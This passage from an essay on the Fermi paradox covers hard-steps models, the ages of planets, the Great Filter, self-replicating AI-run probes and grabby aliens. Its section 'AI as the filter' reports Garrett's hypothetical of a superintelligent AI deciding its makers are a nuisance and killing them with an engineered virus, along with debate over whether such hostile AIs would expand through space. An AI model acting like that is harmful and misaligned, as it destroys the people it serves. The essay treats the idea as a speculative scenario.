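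In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter turned this selection effect into an argument against extraterrestrial intelligence. He compared three times: the age of the Earth when we appeared, about 5 Gyr; the lifetime of the Sun, about 10 Gyr; and the unknown average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable forever. Evolution and the burning of stars seem unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if the unknown time were close to the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier in the Sun's life. Carter concluded that it is much longer. In that case, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth.

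Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, explains the long wait by "hard steps". These are changes that intelligence depends on, such as the appearance of cells with nuclei, but that probably won't happen in the time available. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws of a die and hard with only a dozen. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time τ, and that evolution needs n hard steps with average waiting times τ<sub>i</sub>, all much longer than τ. The chance of completing them is

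$$P \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\tau}{\tau_i}$$

and on the rare planets that succeed, observers appear on average at a time

$$\bar{t} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\tau$$

The brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot in about 1 Gyr. Carter therefore takes τ to be about 6 Gyr, five sixths of which has passed, and the formula gives five steps. Because the inputs are rough, he accepts anything from four to eight, and he prefers six if life began on Mars and then reached the Earth.

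Six hard steps would make civilizations extremely rare. If each step took ten times the available period on average, fewer than one planet in a million would complete all six, or about one in 700 million if the steps had to come in a particular order, as Carter assumes. The Galaxy could then have many older Earths but no older civilization. This rarity answers Ćirković better than the spread in arrival times does. With a single hard step, arrival times do vary by billions of years, because observers on successful planets are equally likely to appear at any point in the habitable period. With six steps in 6 Gyr, about 90% of the successes come in the last 2 Gyr, so a planet with a head start of 1.8 Gyr would usually still be ahead.

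Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, reject Carter's argument. They repeat an earlier critic's point that a single planet is very weak evidence about an average. They also cite the astrophysicist Mario Livio, who doubted that the timescales of evolution and of stars are independent. Life may be unable to move onto land until an ozone layer blocks the star's ultraviolet light, and how long that takes could depend on the star.

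Their main reply is that catastrophes keep setting evolution back. In the 2008 paper, Ćirković and Vukotić simulated this for a billion stars. They took the ages of the planets from Lineweaver and let gamma-ray bursts, which are among the most violent explosions known, strike the Galaxy at random at a rate that falls with time:

$$\nu(t) = \nu_0\, e^{-t/5\ \mathrm{Gyr}}$$

Each burst sends evolution on a given planet back to the start with probability Q. When Q is high, planets that have produced intelligence are rarely much older than Earth, and the paradox largely disappears.

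Ćirković and Vukotić propose this solution, but it means that old planets no longer imply old civilizations. A planet's head start depends on the time since the last reset, so one that formed 1.8 Gyr before ours may have none. The bursts would also have to be very destructive, because at the assumed rate of decline they were only about 3.6 times as frequent when the average Earth-like planet formed as they are today. Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledge that astronomers disagree about how far from a burst life would suffer.

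The simulation also shows that a wide spread in evolution times doesn't resolve the paradox by itself. Ćirković and Vukotić let intelligence take from 100 million to 100 billion years to evolve, with a third of the planets in each factor of ten. If nothing interrupted them, a third of the planets would produce intelligence within 1 billion years, so many civilizations would be far ahead of us even if every planet were the same age as the Earth. Variation helps resolve the paradox only if nearly all the times are too long for intelligence to have evolved yet, as Carter thinks.

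In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the average gap between them is 0.84 Gyr, with the longest gaps two to three times the shortest. Carter's model predicts roughly this even spacing. But an event can be unique without being improbable, for instance if several lineages made the same change and only one has surviving descendants. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth's surface was unfit for complex life until late in its history, and that new forms of life appeared as conditions allowed. They say that they have not refuted Carter, and offer their model as a testable alternative.

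Carter had considered something similar. If large animals need an oxygen-rich atmosphere, the Earth has had one for only about 1 Gyr, and the Earth will stay habitable for another 1 Gyr, then we appeared about halfway through a 2 Gyr window. That timing still fits one or two hard steps, but it fits an easy process that happens to take a billion years equally well, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

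If slow geological change controls the pace of evolution, life might develop at a similar pace on similar planets, and life on the older ones would be ahead of us, as Ćirković supposes. No one knows how similar the pace would be. Ćirković and colleagues mention the planetary scientist Christopher McKay's suggestion that plate tectonics kept oxygen low on Earth, and that complex life might take only 100 million years to appear on a planet without plate tectonics.

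Ćirković has since qualified the Copernican step. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that nobody can say whether we live at a typical time, because an average over the whole future is not well defined. The average rate of star formation can be calculated, but it is zero over an infinite future because stars will form only for a limited period. By that measure, an epoch like ours, in which stars do form, is atypical. They use Lineweaver's ages as an example, since the distribution extends into a future that he did not model. They write that many discussions of Fermi's paradox may become moot without the assumption that our time is typical.

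This weakens Ćirković's own argument less than it might seem to. His argument only requires comparing the Earth with planets that already exist, and Ćirković and Balbi still allow such comparisons within periods when conditions were fairly uniform. Whether the past 10 Gyr were uniform enough depends partly on how often catastrophes interrupted evolution.

### Whether civilizations last

A civilization that arose 1.8 Gyr ago has had time to spread, but also to die out. If civilizations typically lasted 10 million years, nearly all of those alive today would have arisen within the past few tens of millions of years, however old their planets were. We could then infer almost nothing about the ages of living civilizations from the ages of their planets.

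Lineweaver does not infer old civilizations from old planets. In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck*, Aditya Chopra and Lineweaver (2016) argue that most life dies out young. The surface of a young rocky planet tends to become too hot or too cold for liquid water. Life can prevent this only if it evolves quickly enough to regulate greenhouse gases and the share of sunlight the planet reflects, and Chopra and Lineweaver think it rarely does. If they are right, the fourth condition in Lineweaver's 2001 paper, that life is long-lived, usually fails, and most old Earth-like planets are lifeless. Early extinction would reduce the number of old civilizations, but the few surviving biospheres could still be billions of years older than ours. Egan also used planet ages to estimate when observers appear in the Universe, but that estimate doesn't require them to survive afterward.

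Ćirković accepts in his preface that many civilizations may have died out, but says this would only bring a solution closer, not complete it. An explanation has to cover nearly every civilization, because one exception could have settled the Galaxy. Nuclear war might have ended some, but it is hard to see why societies that evolved separately should all destroy themselves. He also expects advanced civilizations to be safe from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. This is reasonable for civilizations that have spread to other stars, but much less so for those still confined to one planet, as ours is. Nobody knows how many get past that stage.

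An extinct civilization might leave traces, but they might not last a billion years. Ćirković and colleagues note that if humans died out soon, nearly every trace of us would be gone in a few million years, apart from satellites in stable orbits and a few space probes. To remain noticeable for 1.8 billion years, a civilization would probably have to build on a far larger scale than we have, or leave machines that repair and copy themselves.

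### Whether we would have noticed

Fermi's question was about visitors, but Ćirković prefers a broader problem, the Great Silence. In the 2016 paper he defines it as the absence of any detectable activity, manifestation or trace of another civilization, anywhere we can see. This is more surprising than the absence of visitors alone, but only if our searches could have detected such traces.

Wright thinks Ćirković makes two doubtful assumptions: that some ancient civilization would by now dominate the Milky Way's energy budget, and that we could hardly have missed it. He suggests instead that Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star to collect its light, may rarely be anywhere near complete, for economic, engineering and physical reasons. He also suggests that the Galaxy may not be silent, because we have barely begun to search, even for the narrowband radio signals that have received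 most attention since the 1960s. Mills and colleagues, including Wright, add that most people who work on such searches don't find the lack of success puzzling.

Ćirković can reply that some searches have covered a great deal of space. He cites surveys of other galaxies that found no civilization using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy. This is evidence against civilizations that use that much energy, but the surveys could easily have missed one that uses far less, even if it were a billion years old.

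Wright's objection is stronger against the Great Silence than against Fermi's original question. Incomplete radio searches can't explain why nobody has settled the Earth, and a head start many times longer than the Fermi–Hart timescale makes that absence harder to explain. Small probes elsewhere in the Solar System, however, could have gone unnoticed. The volume of space involved is so large that Ćirković called it "an act of faith" to say that the Solar System holds no evidence of visits.

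## What the head start adds to arguments about the Great Filter and AI expansion

If no probes are hiding in the Solar System and the sky is as empty as it looks, at least one of Ćirković's other premises is false. In a 1996 online essay, the economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter ends up as a civilization expanding through space. Hanson's path has nine steps: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals, a civilization like ours, and the settlement of space. At least one step must be very improbable.

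Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, sizes the filter by counting stars. More than 10<sup>20</sup> visible stars are billions of years old, and none has produced a civilization we can see. If N is the number of stars and p<sub>i</sub> the chance of passing each step, then roughly

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_9 \lesssim \frac{1}{N}$$

If an early step such as the origin of life accounts for nearly all of this improbability, the filter is behind us and doesn't affect our future. If the early steps are easy, the filter is ahead, and something stops nearly every civilization at about our stage. The filter could also be partly behind us and partly ahead. Hanson points out that if even a tenth of it lies ahead, measured in powers of ten, our chance of expanding is below 1%, because a tenth of 20 powers of ten is a factor of 100.

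Stars count toward N only if their planets have had enough time. Lineweaver's estimate makes it much less likely that we are the first civilization. The lack of signs of others therefore has to be explained more by civilizations rarely arising or ending early.

The exact share of Earth-like planets older than Earth hardly affects the size of the filter, though. Lowering it from three quarters to 1% reduces the number of planets to count from 0.75N to 0.01N. That changes the filter by a factor of 75, or less than two of its 20 powers of ten. The disputes over metallicity and giant planets change its size even less.

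We also can't locate the filter from the ages, since the planets would be just as old whether life almost never starts or civilizations always destroy themselves. Other discoveries could help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that finding independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

### How surprising an empty Galaxy is

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the lack of evidence for other civilizations is puzzling only to people who are overconfident in their estimates. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilization around a given star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about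 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because a few low factors make the product tiny.

The real uncertainty is much larger, mainly because nobody knows how easily life starts. Sandberg and colleagues write the share of suitable planets on which it does as

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable material, V is the volume and t is the time available. They put the uncertainty in the product λVt at 200 powers of ten or more, of which time contributes about three. A planet's age enters only through t. Lineweaver's average planet has had 6.4 Gyr and the Earth 4.6 Gyr, a difference of 0.14 of a power of ten. Knowing the ages of planets therefore does almost nothing to settle whether the Galaxy should be full or empty.

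Using a middle estimate of one origin of life per planet, Sandberg and colleagues find a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable Universe. The 200 powers of ten are a judgement, and anyone who thinks that life starts readily will reject them. But a second method, which recombines other researchers' published estimates for each factor, still gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

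They then took into account that we have detected no other civilizations. If we can be sure that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rises to 99.6%. Their median estimate for the origin of life falls by a factor of about 10<sup>37</sup>, while their estimate of how long civilizations last hardly changes. The improbable step is therefore probably behind us. This conclusion could change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven powers of ten.

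### Probes from other galaxies

Most versions of Fermi's paradox consider only the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilization able to settle its own galaxy could reach others too. They cite Lineweaver for the claim that the Earth is a latecomer, but their preprint of March 2013 misstates the figure, giving the median age of terrestrial planets as "1.8–0.9 times greater than the age of the Earth". A ± sign has apparently become a dash, and a difference in billions of years has become a multiple. Multiplying the Earth's age by these numbers gives 8.3 and 4.1 Gyr, the second of which is less than the Earth's age. The error doesn't affect their results, because they never use the figure in a calculation.

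They assume that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control, and that any task someone can perform can be automated. Nature contains intelligence and things that copy themselves, so the first assumption allows for self-replicating machines run by AI. The second allows such machines to do work on any scale, given time and energy.

An early design for a self-replicating probe, from 1980, had a 500-ton replicator that took 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg keep 500 tons as an upper limit but expect something far smaller. An acorn can weigh one gram, and it grows into a tree, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They settle on 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms, though nobody knows how to build such a machine.

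To launch the probes, machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would power more mining, so the job would take only about 31 years. Fixed launchers would fire the probes, which would need rockets only for braking. The type of rocket limits the speed:

- Fission allows 50% of the speed of light, with a launch mass of 35 tons.
- Fusion allows 80%, with 15 tons.
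- Antimatter allows 99%, with 5 kilograms.

Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the Sun's energy output. With the 500-ton replicator, it would take up to 11,400 years of that output, which is still short compared with the ages of planets.

Armstrong and Sandberg then ran the trajectories backward, to count the galaxies from which a probe could have reached us by now:

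| Launch date | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gyr ago | 263,000 | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
| 2 Gyr ago | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 3 Gyr ago | 10.7 million | 38.0 million | 64.6 million |
| 4 Gyr ago | 31.4 million | 106 million | 174 million |
| 5 Gyr ago | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

The number of galaxies within reach depends heavily on the head start, because the reachable volume grows slightly faster than the cube of the travel time. If technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, a planet's head start is roughly the time since its first possible launch. Scaling from the table gives about 1.8 million galaxies within reach at half the speed of light for a head start of 1.8 Gyr. The lower end of Lineweaver's error bar, 0.9 Gyr, gives about 190,000, and the 2.8 Gyr that Zackrisson and colleagues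 found gives about 8 million. Even 190,000 galaxies would greatly increase the number of planets that could have sent us visitors.

The largest figure, 388 million, is much less secure. It requires planets about 5 Gyr older than the Earth, and fewer than one in six planets in Lineweaver's distribution are that old. Armstrong and Sandberg justify going back so far by citing the 2004 finding that 75% of the Milky Way's candidate stars for complex life are older than the Sun. That finding describes our Galaxy, so the 2001 estimate is the relevant one for visitors from other galaxies.

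Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond our local group of galaxies would become difficult. Carl Sagan and William Newman raised another objection, that sensible civilizations would never build self-replicating probes because the probes might multiply out of control. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that researchers have been too quick to rule such probes out. Armstrong and Sandberg answer objections about motive by arguing that restraint would have to be universal, because a single faction that wanted to spread, or to escape from the others, could launch probes by itself.

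### AI as the filter

If AI can run a probe, it may also be able to destroy the civilization that would have launched it. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes two ways this could happen. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and stumble into a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers are a nuisance and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. Settling other planets would protect a civilization, but Garrett, a radio astronomer, expects AI to develop much faster than spaceflight. He therefore gives technical civilizations a lifetime L of 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the number in the Galaxy at any time is

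$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

or one to two. On this view a head start is worthless, since a civilization that arose 1.8 Gyr ago also died about 1.8 Gyr ago.

A well-known reply, at least as old as 2012, is that an AI that replaced its makers could also spread through space, and we see no such AI. The blog post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") takes the idea from Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence can't be the disaster that stops civilizations, because it "should be visible". The post also credits a longer article that Katja Grace wrote a couple of years earlier. It is uncertain whether Hanson or Grace thought of it first.

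The reply doesn't imply that AI is safe. If hardly any civilizations ever reach our stage, the silence is compatible with AI destroying all of them. The silence is evidence against there being many civilizations like ours and an AI that usually kills them and then expands. Older planets strengthen this argument, because an AI built 1.8 Gyr ago would have had ample time to get here.

The reply doesn't apply to Garrett's war scenario, in which the AI and its makers perish together, but it does apply to his superintelligence scenario. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to spreading through the Galaxy, and he treats the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as further evidence that a filter exists, but this doesn't explain what stops the machines. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that most hostile AIs may be unstable, for example because their goals contradict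 each other, and fail before they spread. Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed in 2024 that AI might have no urge to expand, because evolution didn't shape it. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably expand.

Both suggestions could be true of many AIs, but a few exceptions would leave the paradox almost unchanged, as with other ways civilizations might end early.

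Garrett has since explored a different explanation. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he supposes that machine civilizations last for a very long time but soon switch to technology we can't detect. A civilization is detectable while its technology level K lies between a minimum and a maximum, and K grows exponentially at a rate α, so the detectable period is

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

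If the maximum is a million times the minimum, there are about 20 doublings between them. A civilization whose technology doubles every 25 years is then detectable for about 500 years, and one whose technology doubles every year is detectable for about 20 years. This could explain why radio searches find nothing, but not why no other civilization has settled the Solar System.

Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that AI makes the paradox worse because it allows a civilization to expand using few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each of them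 in 10,000 years.

Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that a rational AI might reject expansion, if the motives for it are mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that a rational AI would still want backups whenever

$$pV > c$$

Here p is the chance per billion years that a disaster destroys a civilization confined to one place, V is the value of surviving, and c is the cost of the backups. The inequality favours sending probes because c is tiny, but it leaves out the risk that a backup becomes a rival. Ivliev needs only some civilizations to accept the inequality, though, and concludes that probably no civilization near enough to reach us ever built a space industry that AI could run and extend.

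Ivliev also expects any expansion to be quiet, with small probes that use little energy, which makes the conclusion harder to test.

### Why observers might see an empty sky

Readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* also suggested that an AI might expand at nearly the speed of light. Its light would then reach a planet only shortly before the AI did, so almost nobody would see it coming. One reader replied that this can't be the whole answer, because if such expansions were common, most civilizations that see an empty sky would have appeared much earlier than ours, before the space filled up. Lineweaver's result supports this reply because it suggests that many planets could have hosted earlier observers.

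Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, turned the idea into a model with a definite birth rate. They assume that some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand at the same constant speed in every direction, visibly change the space they occupy, never die out unless another grabby civilization displaces them, and prevent independent civilizations like ours from arising there. The chance that one has started in a given region by time t grows as

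$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

The power n reflects the number of improbable steps, as in Carter's argument. Hanson and colleagues use 6 and consider 3 to 12 plausible. They set the timescale k by treating our own date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization.

The third quantity is the speed of expansion s, which they infer from the empty sky. A simple case shows how, ignoring the expansion of the Universe. Consider all the places from which the light of a civilization that started at some past date could have reached us. The share from which the civilization itself would also have arrived is

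$$\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)^3$$

where c is now the speed of light. At half the speed of light the share is one eighth, so most of the civilizations within view would still be on their way, and we would see them. At 99% of the speed of light it is 97%. Nearly every civilization that we could have seen would already be here, and we would not exist to look for it. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

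They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the Universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These civilizations are still very rare, at roughly one per million galaxies. An empty sky is therefore unsurprising even if most planets are older than ours, because very few of those planets ever produce a grabby civilization. The Milky Way is empty because the steps required are improbable, and the selection effect explains why we don't see the expansion.

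The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. We should expect even one other civilization in the whole history of our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations becomes grabby. Many past civilizations in the Galaxy would therefore mean that a large part of the filter is still ahead of us.

Every assumption is open to challenge. If expansion is as quiet as Ivliev expects, we can infer little about its speed from the empty sky. Hanson and colleagues accept this and suggest that astronomers might then look for faint circular borders in the sky. Ćirković and Balbi question steps like treating our date as typical. Another reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* asked why, if expanding civilizations contain vast numbers of observers, we aren't among them. The model doesn't address this question because it covers only observers outside the occupied regions.

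The idea that improbable steps occurred is also less secure than it seemed in 2021, when Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of it. Mills and colleagues have since published one. If there weren't several improbable steps, and planets of small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, then we aren't especially early among all the civilizations that will ever exist, and the model has much less to explain.

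If a civilization requires six improbable steps, the chance that a planet has produced one grows as the sixth power of the planet's age. A planet 6.4 Gyr old that stayed habitable would be about seven times as likely to have done so as one of Earth's age. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if there are more than about four such steps, and some planets stay habitable for over 20 Gyr, fewer than about 10% of the stars that have produced advanced life by now should be as young as the Sun. To account for the Sun's youth, they suggest that the number of steps on a single planet is lower, or that life completed some of them near an older star before it reached Earth.
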